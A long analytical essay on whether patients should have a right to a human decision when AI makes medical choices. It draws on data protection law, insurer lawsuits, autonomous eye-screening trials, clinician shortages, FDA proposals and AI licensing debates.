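In *A Right to a Human Decision*, law professor Huq (2020) rejects all the main arguments for a general right to a human decision. Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure that the decision-maker treats them as individuals, or limit the power of governments and large companies.

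Huq doubts that human decisions are always more accurate. In Flint, Michigan, a machine-learning tool was highly effective at finding dangerous water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and officials who chose where to dig without it found far fewer dangerous pipes. Huq also questions the assumption that machines rely only on group statistics while people consider the individual. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from her age and blood pressure is also generalizing from other patients.

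He also does not expect individual rights to do much about the power of large organizations, because scattered individuals under pressure would each have to know about the right and decide to use it. To counter complacent reliance on machines, he suggests frequent audits rather than waiting for the people affected to complain.

In one of his examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was turned down for housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. But a right to contest the decision could have got her the same help without a person having to make every decision, so the example favours human decisions less than it seems to.

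Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means that the machine doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is just as critical of the existing right, concluding that it has achieved none of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to find other ways of supporting human agency, because keeping humans in the loop isn't enough.

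Huq's argument covers less of medicine than it might seem to, because he limits it to decisions by the state and thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. The ethical exception would exclude the choice between chemotherapy and a gentler treatment, unless the patient makes it herself, but not the reading of a retinal photograph. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise argue that human flaws alone don't justify replacing people with machines, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is much more persuasive for deciding when to stop treating a dying man than for deciding whether a retina shows disease.

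### What patients say they want

There is little good evidence about patients' preferences. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reported in 2021 on focus groups whose participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes. They were also uncomfortable relying on it without seeing the reasons for its recommendations. But these discussions took place before ChatGPT existed, and focus groups can't show how common a view is. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but that question wasn't about AI.

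People's behaviour suggests that they are more willing to use AI than this. They ask Microsoft's products millions of health questions every day, for example. Huq also mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that had been used by one to two million people. Some found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and someone with symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection might prefer software for the same reason. But asking a chatbot a question is very different from letting it choose a treatment, and many chatbot users may have had no affordable alternative.

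Doctors' views are clearer. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a 2026 survey by Sermo, a physician network, in which no respondent wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight. But nearly a quarter of prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs by itself for uncomplicated patients. Respondents may accept AI acting alone on a specific, limited task but reject the general idea. Neither survey shows what patients want, and doctors have their own jobs and authority to consider.

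A more useful survey would offer patients realistic choices, such as an AI's answer tonight or a doctor's in three weeks, and tell them the error rate of each. Even then, the results wouldn't settle what patients are entitled to. If 90% preferred the AI, the other 10% might still have a good claim to refuse it.

### Credit scores and Article 22

The best-known legal right to a human decision comes from data protection law. France restricted automated profiling in official decisions in 1978. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example.

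A company may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An online clinic could try to get this consent with a tick box, and Huq warns that companies might collect consent routinely.

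The word "solely" seems to leave a large loophole, since a company could have an employee approve every automated decision. Official guidance requires human review to be meaningful, but Huq notes that the GDPR doesn't include a way to judge the quality of that review.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As TLT's *SCHUFA case* explains, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score SCHUFA had calculated. SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say an employee had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

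The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023). It also wanted to prevent a gap in protection, because people subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic and could lose that right if nobody's output counted as the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without invoking it. Michalsons notes that the court let the German court decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring.

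The same reasoning could apply to medicine. If a nurse approves every discharge that an AI proposes, the AI has arguably made the decision, even if the nurse is recorded as having made it. At the two NHS trusts where second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, the human check was clearly real. A court could therefore learn more from how often reviewers disagree with the AI than from whether there is a reviewer, though a low rate of disagreement might also mean that the AI is very good.

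However, the SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, and *A health-conformant reading* finds that European patients' rights law contains no explicit right to avoid automated medical decisions. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter that would create that right and a right to meaningful human contact. The EU's AI Act separately regulates human oversight of high-risk systems.

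Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states no longer included that change.

### When an insurer's software says no

A health insurer makes decisions about money, as a lender does, but its refusal can stop a patient's treatment. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died accused the American insurer of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. The algorithm forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families claim that UnitedHealth relied on these forecasts over the judgement of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only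 helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. He did not rule on whether the accusations were true, and no court appears to have done so since.

The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, out of 100,000 denials, about 200 patients would appeal and more than 180 would win. This doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because patients with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal. But nobody would have checked the other 99,800 denials. A right to contest a denial does little for frail people who have just left hospital if they don't know about it or are too ill to use it.

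California instead requires a human decision before care is refused. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Software can still help with these decisions and can approve requests by itself. The law applies only to health plans that California regulates, which excludes many employers' plans and the federally regulated Medicare plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case.

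### Why medical care is different

An insurer saves money when it refuses care, at least in the short term, so patients have good reason to distrust software that it chose and configured. A clinic usually has more reason to want its patients to recover. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger in insurance than in care. But a physician who reviews requests for the insurer works for the company that saves money by refusing them, and needs enough time and independence to disagree with the software.

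Clinics can also have bad incentives. A company that earns $4 for each prescription it renews gains from approving too many. A hospital with a fixed budget saves money when software discharges patients. Regulators could follow California's approach and require human review of whichever decision benefits the organization financially, which would be renewals at the company and discharges at the hospital.

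A patient whom an AI offers chemotherapy can ask questions, seek a second opinion or say no, but a patient whom it refuses chemotherapy can't treat herself. This suggests that people should have a stronger claim to a human decision when an AI withholds care than when it offers it. But with the systems furthest along in practice, such as those that clear X-rays and skin lesions, only the people turned away go without a clinician's review. This can still be justified if missed diagnoses are rare enough, but patients whose symptoms continue need an easy way to be seen again.

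Finally, for life-critical decisions, a right to human review has to work before the AI's decision takes effect. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a month later, though someone else may have bought the house by then. An insurer that wrongly refuses to cover nursing care can repay a family that paid for it in the meantime, but it can't undo the harm if the patient died without care. A patient whom an AI wrongly sends home with a heart attack may die before anyone reads his complaint. If he asks for a doctor, the AI should escalate his case immediately, and a clinician has to be available to take it at any hour.

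## Does a shortage of clinicians justify care by AI alone?

A right to a human decision does little for someone who can't get an appointment. Supporters of autonomous AI therefore object when critics compare it with an attentive specialist, because without it many patients would wait months or see nobody. The Week's *AI* quotes Matthew Allen of The Salt Lake Tribune, who thinks skeptics imagine everyone already gets high-quality care. It also quotes Jackie Snow of Quartz, who says ChatGPT may be the closest thing to a second opinion that the 25 million Americans without health insurance can afford.

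Like the PHTI workshop, these supporters compare AI with the care patients get now, so they require only that it leave patients better off than they would be without it. AI can still leave patients worse off, for instance by prescribing a dangerous drug to someone who would have recovered without treatment.

### How large is the shortage?

The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of between 13,500 and 86,000 physicians by 2036. It represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, which would benefit from more money for training. The World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers, including doctors, nurses and midwives, by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. An estimated one billion people lack access to essential health services, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases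 real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023).

A country can have enough doctors overall and still have rural districts with none, so national totals don't show who goes without care. The forecasts also depend on how many patients each doctor can see, which AI may change.

### Stretching clinicians or substituting for them

Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI could ease the shortage in two ways. It could help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians limits the gain, and a faster pace may burn them out. Or it could handle some patients with little or no human supervision. Bergman calls the second option the only one that actually expands capacity.

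Suppose 100 people a day need care in a district with three doctors, each of whom can see 20. If AI makes the doctors 10% faster, they can see 66 people instead of 60. If AI handles 40 routine cases by itself, the doctors can see the other 60 and everyone gets care. Software that speeds up doctors does not help a district with no doctors.

Some of the gains from speeding up doctors have been small so far. The Tradeoffs interview *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) cites a study in which AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, cut doctors' documentation time by 5% to 10%. In the interview, Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says a hospital might use the saved time to give each doctor one more patient a day.

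Bergman goes too far in calling substitution the only way to add capacity, because training more clinicians also adds it, though slowly. His own example of substitution would take less of a clinician's time but still require a clinician. He imagines a licensed AI in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI might take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician, and it would pass serious cases to a human.

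Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel argue in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that decides alone. But they don't think the shortage excuses weak oversight, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

### Eye examinations for young people in Baltimore

Two randomized trials tested whether autonomous AI improves access to care. Both used IDx-DR, the software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, co-wrote both papers.

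*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. About half had a five-to-ten-minute AI eye examination during their visit to the diabetes clinic. The researchers referred the others to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and explained why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of the 82 people analysed in the other group within six months.

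The trial's design guaranteed much of this difference. The AI group had nothing more to do, while the others had to make and travel to an appointment. The clinic could have removed the same obstacle by photographing the others' eyes and sending the images to a human grader. The trial is therefore better evidence for testing people where they already are than for letting AI decide alone.

The number of cases each approach found is more informative. The AI flagged 25 people. A retina specialist also checked every image, because the FDA had not cleared the software for anyone under 22, and estimated the AI's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. These figures imply that about 10 of the 25 had eye disease. If the disease was equally common in the other group, about 10 people in that group had it too. But usual care found no cases, because none of the 18 who went for an examination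 had the disease.

### A crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh

Abramoff and colleagues ran their trial at an eye clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had far more patients than they could see. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without AI. On AI days, eligible patients with diabetes went home if the software found no disease, and the specialists saw the rest. On the other days, the specialists saw everyone.

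The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist-hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. The specialists saw about 1.12 people with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day. The gain came from the 331 people whom the AI sent home, which is what Bergman means by substitution.

The AI probably missed eye disease in about six of those 331 people, based on its sensitivity of 93.9% and specificity of 84.0% compared with human graders. A specialist would have examined those six on an ordinary day. Instead, specialists saw 331 other people with diabetes. That looks like a good trade if those other people were sicker, and the patients whom specialists saw after an AI examination did have more complex problems. A clinic with spare appointments would have less reason to accept it.

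### Did diagnosis lead to treatment?

A diagnosis saves someone's sight only if treatment follows, and neither trial showed that AI led to more treatment. In Bangladesh, the clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with AI and 0.70 without it. Those rates are based on only about 31 treatments with AI and 38 without, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement.

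In Baltimore, 16 of the 25 people the AI flagged (64%) saw an eye specialist or optometrist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare that rate with the 22% of the other group who went for an examination. But the 16 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the other group had only heard that they were due for a check. The trial did not measure treatment or eyesight.

A trial in Rwanda was a fairer comparison because everyone in it needed a referral. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients went to their referral appointment if they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% if they waited for a human grader. Immediate results seem to help, but nearly half of the patients who got them didn't go.

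A clinic may be able to get some of this benefit without letting AI make decisions alone. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes an American study in which AI assisted human graders. Follow-up was 35.5% with the AI and 12% without it, though the study did not randomize patients.

These results resemble those of the Kenyan trial, in which an LLM improved clinicians' diagnoses but did not reduce treatment failure. In eye care, the obstacles may include travel costs and a shortage of people who can give the treatment, and software that reads photographs can't remove either.

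### Missed cases and people never screened

A hypothetical example shows when AI screening is better than no screening. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have diabetes, and 100 of them have eye disease that needs treatment. Without AI, 22% of people get an eye examination, as in Baltimore. If the examination finds every case and everyone diagnosed gets treated, 22 of the 100 people with eye disease would be treated and 78 would not.

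Now suppose an AI with a sensitivity of 87% screens everyone. It finds 87 cases and misses 13. If one in five untreated cases leads to serious sight loss, about three people would have serious sight loss because the AI missed their disease, compared with about 16 because they weren't screened.

But this assumes that everyone the AI flags gets treated. If only 64% see a specialist, 56 people get treatment and 44 don't, so about nine lose their sight. The AI is still better, as it will be whenever:

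*AI's sensitivity × share of flagged people who get treated > share of people already examined*

Here, 0.87 × 0.64 is 0.56, well above 0.22. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result.

| Assumption changed | Untreated with AI | Untreated without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 |
| Only 20% of flagged people get treated | 83 | 78 |
| AI finds only 33% of cases | 79 | 78 |
| 70% of people already get an examination | 44 | 30 |

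All of these changes are plausible. Wolf and colleagues report that after remote eye screening, as few as 5% to 30% of people who need a specialist go to one. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% at the University of Michigan, although retinal AI has been much more sensitive. Between 35% and 72% of young Americans with diabetes already get the recommended eye examinations.

The calculation also assumes that a false all-clear is no worse than never being screened. It could be worse, because someone with blurred vision may delay seeking help if software has just reported that her eyes are fine. A false all-clear would have to do nearly four times as much harm as no screening to cancel the AI's advantage in the first row. That seems unlikely for eye disease, but it could easily happen with chest pain if a false all-clear kept people at home who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

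Human grading may also be a better comparison than no screening, since the district could photograph everyone's eyes and have people read the images later. Suppose the graders find 95 of the 100 cases. With the follow-up rates from Rwanda, 38 people would get treated after human grading and 45 after AI screening. AI screening would therefore help only seven more people than human grading, compared with 34 more than no screening.

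### When a clinician is available

If a patient could see a competent doctor today, the shortage is no reason to send her to an AI. In the last row of the table, 70% of people already get an eye examination, and if the district replaces it with AI, 14 more people go untreated. But if the district keeps the examinations and offers AI only to the other 30%, about 17 more people get treated. A shortage therefore justifies AI only for the people whom clinicians don't reach.

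Emanuel and Baker-Butler make a separate argument for using AI even where doctors are available. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a reply that Wachter published on his website, they cite studies in which American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe inappropriate drugs to between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions. They are right to compare AI with doctors' actual performance, but we can't conclude from the number of mistakes doctors make that AI would make fewer with the same patients. That requires a direct comparison, whether or not there is a shortage.

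Availability is also a matter of degree. A three-week wait is tolerable for a stable rash but not for chest pain. Someone with chest pain in a city can usually reach an emergency department the same day. In a remote village, an AI that correctly told the patient to go to a hospital could save her life if there was one she could reach.

### Coach class

Wachter expects AI to divide patients by income. He told Tradeoffs that basic care may become like "coach on an airplane": safe, generally effective and perhaps convenient, but impersonal. AI would handle vaccinations and many chronic diseases, and people who could afford to would pay extra for a human. His example was a psychiatrist who charges $300 an hour and an AI that costs $20 a month.

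He does not think this is necessarily bad. Many Americans without good insurance currently can't see a primary care doctor and end up in the emergency department. If AI gave them good care, and wealthier people paid for more personal attention without getting better results, he would see nothing very wrong with it.

Whether a shortage of clinicians justifies AI-only care depends largely on who receives it. People who had no doctor could gain from it. But an insurer could also sell a cheaper plan without doctors to people who now have one, and they might be worse off. Both would widen the use of AI, but only the first would improve access. The physician Rajiva Gupta argues in the Hindustan Times that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor.

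Patients don't always regard AI as inferior care. In Baltimore, 85% of the people who had the AI examination said they were likely to choose it next time, compared with 57% for an ordinary eye examination. But they also had the staff of a diabetes clinic, so the result doesn't show that they would accept AI as their only source of care.

### Less testing and less information

Developers may have tested AI least on the people who need it most. *Novel artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* warns that retinal AI may perform poorly outside the populations that supplied its training data, and so widen health disparities. IDx-DR performed fairly well in Bangladesh, but it flagged 16% of healthy people there, compared with about 9% in its American trial. The two studies used different standards, which may explain part of the gap. An unnecessary referral is also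 a greater burden if the nearest specialist is a day's journey away.

Patients in these places may not know that AI is making the decision. Brown and Yamoah describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. Its makers designed it to work without trained readers or an internet connection, so it is useful where there are no radiologists. In an early Tanzanian study, it had an 84% chance of giving a higher score to someone with tuberculosis than to someone without it. The researchers who ran that study called for more work on the ethical and practical questions, but later users of the software have not always done this work. As in Zambia, clinics don't tell patients about the software or offer them a human reader.

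In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that collect symptoms and recommend what to do. For some people, this may be the only advice they get before deciding whether to see a clinician. Brown and Yamoah found no enforceable rule requiring the companies to disclose the AI's role. Their study relies on published documents, not interviews, so it can't show how many patients misunderstand what they are using.

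One proposal would require every system to tell patients about the AI in plain language, explain its findings, and let a patient or clinician request human review before anyone acts on the result. Human review is hardest to provide where the shortage is worst. If no clinician is available even by phone, strictly enforcing that requirement would shut the service down and leave patients with nothing. The shortage may therefore excuse the lack of a human reader, but it doesn't excuse keeping patients uninformed, because a health worker can tell a patient in one sentence that a computer read her X-ray.

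### Would AI reduce the pressure to train clinicians?

A government that buys AI as a stopgap may then train fewer clinicians. Abramoff and colleagues present greater efficiency as an alternative to expanding the workforce, because training takes money and time that a country may not have. This is sensible advice for a clinic with patients waiting today. But if a health ministry follows it for 20 years, districts without a doctor will still have none, and the ministry will still be able to justify AI as better than no care.

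Predictions about AI are a poor reason to train fewer clinicians. Wachter says that ten years ago he would have expected radiologists to lose their jobs before he could nap in a driverless car. His hospital now can't hire radiologists fast enough, and he doesn't expect AI to replace any doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years. A country that had stopped training radiologists a decade ago would now have a worse shortage.

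AI could also increase the demand for clinicians. If screening finds 87 people with eye disease where examinations used to find 22, the district needs more people who can treat them. The extra diagnoses would give the ministry evidence of how many specialists it lacks, but patients would benefit only if the ministry then trained or hired more specialists.

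## Under what conditions could an AI be allowed to decide alone?

Even a district with no doctor needs a way to tell whether an AI is better or worse than no care. Regulators have long experience judging defibrillators and insulin pumps but have barely started judging LLMs. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### The FDA's discussion paper

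The fullest official attempt so far to say when an AI could decide alone is the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

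The paper's grid rates each function of a device by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes four positions on the axis for what the device does:

1. It supplies information, such as a patient's risk of future heart disease.
2. It directs somebody to act, for instance by strongly recommending emergency care.
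3. It acts, for instance by prescribing a drug, while a health professional supervises.
4. It acts with no supervision.

AIs with the same degree of independence can pose very different risks. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, because that drug can cause fatal bleeding in the brain.

The four positions can understate how much an AI decides. An AI that tells a patient to double her dose counts as only giving information, but she can take the extra tablet before any clinician reviews her case. The FDA recognizes part of this problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong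 answer. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes the software's advice less directive, and how to assess a chatbot that gradually moves from giving general information to telling the patient what to do.

The two axes indicate how much scrutiny a device needs, not whether anyone should use it. The paper doesn't cover AEDs because they aren't generative AI, but an AED would fall in the grid's highest-risk corner because it decides by itself whether to shock, and a mistake can kill. Few people would conclude that it should wait for a cardiologist, since the patient could die during the delay, a risk the grid leaves out.

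### Testing an AI like a doctor

Because nobody can test an LLM on every possible input, the FDA is considering a two-stage "competency-based" evaluation, modelled on how doctors are evaluated. The first stage, benchmarking, resembles a board examination. It would test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour, and whether it still performs well in new settings. The second, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice and would show that the device works with real or realistic patients. For this stage, a company might use old records, shadow running (in which the device's output doesn't affect care), actors playing patients, clinicians' assessments of real cases or a randomized trial, and would have to justify its choice given the risk.

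Companies would test the finished product, not only the LLM inside it. This is sensible because the instructions and safeguards a company adds can change how the same LLM treats a patient. The FDA also asks whether independent organizations could keep the test datasets or run some of the tests. That would make it harder for a company to tune its product to the test questions.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA discusses how to measure performance, but not how a company should set the standard its device must meet. Utah likewise approved the Doctronic pilot without setting a passing score. Lenz also thinks that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are largely new names for tests that device makers already do.

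The boldest idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases and watch for drift. But monitoring can only make up for weaker testing if it finds a problem before the AI has hurt many people. A rough estimate is:

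*injuries before the first review = injury rate × cases per day × days until the review*

Suppose an AI causes one serious injury per 1,000 cases, a rate that the tests before sale couldn't rule out. If it handles 2,000 cases a day, it would injure about 60 people before a review at 30 days. Clinicians who then checked a random 5% of the cases would see about three of those injuries. Limiting the AI to 100 cases a day would cut the injuries to about three, but a 5% sample would probably include none of them. A cautious launch should therefore limit the number of patients and check what happened to every one.

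Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the agency may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

Updates are another difficulty, because many devices will run on another company's LLM, which that company may change when it likes. The FDA can already approve a plan for specified future changes along with the device (a predetermined change control plan), but a device maker can't plan changes that another company will make. The FDA suggests that LLM developers could give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that filing this information would not authorize the model for any particular use. It also notes the FDA's concern about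 AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves, especially if one controls another medical device.

### The FDA's pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which it announced on 5 December 2025, according to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. The pilot is for digital health devices in general, not specifically for generative AI. The FDA says a manufacturer can ask it not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while the company collects and reports data on the device's performance. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

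The eligible conditions include prediabetes, back strain and depression. Prediabetes and back strain are good places to start, because a bad device will do little harm before anyone notices the problem. Depression is a less obvious choice, since a patient can become suicidal between data reports.

TEMPO is tied to a Medicare payment model, in operation since July 2026, that rewards companies for measurable improvements in patients' health instead of paying for each service. But patients often improve for reasons other than the device, so showing that it helped will require a good comparison group.

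The FDA chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, as the first participant in TEMPO. Dexcom's program helps patients and clinicians monitor glucose and nutrition, offers tailored guidance and aids screening for diabetes. It informs people's decisions and doesn't prescribe drugs. The FDA may learn a lot from TEMPO about how to monitor devices after launch, but it will learn little from Dexcom's program about whether an AI can safely make life-critical decisions.

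### American and European law

American federal law generally requires a licensed practitioner to authorize a prescription drug. Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) in January 2025. It would let an AI count as that practitioner if the state authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized the software. The bill would settle whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. It wouldn't cover Utah's Doctronic pilot as it stands, because the pilot is outside the FDA's process.

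The bill sets no standard for accuracy, supervision or liability, so patients' safety would depend on what the states and the FDA required. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

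Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each medical decision. It does require two people to confirm a match from certain remote identification systems, such as those that recognize faces, before anyone acts on it, which suggests that the lack of a similar rule for medicine was deliberate. A clinician "on the loop", who supervises the system without approving each decision, could therefore satisfy the article, but only if she could intervene in time, for instance before a patient takes a fatal dose.

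An amending law that took effect in July 2026 gave hospitals and companies longer to prepare for the act's duties on high-risk AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists individually, such as emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices.

### Licences for AI

Some researchers want to license AI rather than only borrow ideas from medical training. The physician Eric Bressman and colleagues argued for licensing in 2025, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed their own framework in 2026. A licensing system would consist mainly of examinations, a period of supervised practice, a defined scope, regular renewal and a federal office to run it.

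Licensing AI much as doctors are licensed has advantages. Nobody can test a doctor or an AI on every possible patient. For doctors, society relies instead on examinations, years of supervision, limits on what each professional may do, and a board that can take the licence away. A licence with a defined scope would let an AI renew a prescription for a blood pressure drug but not start one. Having to renew the licence would force the company to show that this year's version still works.

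The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and the Cicero Institute, two free-market policy organizations, have instead written model bills for state legislatures to copy. A state law could give a company lasting permission, unlike Utah's temporary sandbox agreements. But a state can't waive the FDA's authority over medical devices, and a company could launch in whichever state had the lowest standard. A federal office would prevent this, but if it set a bad standard, that standard would apply to the whole country.

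The most serious objection to licensing is that an exam designed for people may not reveal how a machine fails. A licensing exam tests only a tiny part of what a doctor needs to know. It works because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can interpret complicated blood tests will almost certainly notice the error if a baby's chart lists her weight as 70 kg. An AI with the same exam score might miss it and calculate the dose for 70 kg. In a Medscape article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, an expert named McCoy uses the term "fragile frontier" to describe how an AI model can do extremely well on one test and terribly on another.

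An average score can hide a weakness in one area. Suppose two AIs each answer 380 of 400 questions correctly. The first makes 20 mistakes scattered across rare diseases, while the second gets 20 of the 25 questions about kidney failure wrong and everything else right. Both score 95%, but the second would be dangerous to patients with kidney failure.

Examiners could deal with this by setting a separate pass mark for each group of high-risk patients. They could also use tests that no human candidate would tolerate, such as asking the same question in 50 wordings, or removing the one test result that matters and checking whether the AI asks for it. The questions would have to be new, because an LLM may have been trained on published ones. So the objection to giving an AI the doctors' examination is strong, but it applies much less to an examination designed to find machine failures.

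During supervised practice, clinicians may defer too readily to the AI, which is known as automation bias. Discipline also works differently for an AI. A doctor is careful partly because she is afraid of losing her licence, but the threat of suspending an AI can deter only the company behind it. Suspending a doctor affects only her own patients, whereas if 500,000 people depend on an AI for their prescriptions, a regulator may hesitate to suspend it even when suspension is warranted, unless somebody has planned who will take over.

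McCoy expects safeguards to accumulate piecemeal, some of them through malpractice lawsuits. That may be realistic, but a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt.

### The case for keeping physicians in charge

The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out licensing AI. The framework on the physician's role that the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: preserving patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in how medicine works, overseeing the use of technology, and preparing the next generation of doctors. The AMA accepts that technology could take over some of the work physicians do today, and wants physicians to help decide which work.

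A good argument for this position is that patients don't always have the problem the AI is there to handle. For example, a man might ask for a refill of his asthma inhaler, which he needs more often because his heart is failing. The AI could process the refill correctly and still give him the wrong care. The American College of Physicians (2026) notes in its June letter to Utah's licensing board that a patient's goals for treatment may also have changed since the last prescription. On this view, a physician contributes mainly by noticing when the task itself is the wrong one, and a test of how well an AI performs the task will not measure that ability.

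Letting AI decide alone could also weaken clinical training. The AMA wants future physicians to keep enough independent expertise to oversee AI. If AI handled all the routine cases, young doctors would see few ordinary patients and might never learn to recognize an ordinary case. Twenty years later, a hospital could have nobody competent to audit its AI. Role separation would make this worse unless the hospital set aside some routine cases for trainees.

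The American College of Physicians (ACP) published a separate ethics paper at the end of August. According to the ACP's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026), AI should augment clinical decisions and preserve physicians' judgement. epocrates reports that the ACP considers local governance essential because the FDA closely reviews so few aspects of AI-enabled devices. A large teaching hospital may be able to govern its own AI, but a rural clinic with two doctors and no statistician probably can't, even though it has more reason to want AI.

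These organizations are less absolute than they sometimes sound. In its letter, the ACP leaves room for unreviewed renewals if independent evidence supports them, near misses are reported, and lines of responsibility are clear. The AMA goes further in its October framework for AI agents. Kallur reports that, under this framework, clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and oversight can change as the evidence does. The AMA asks what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do so, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable.

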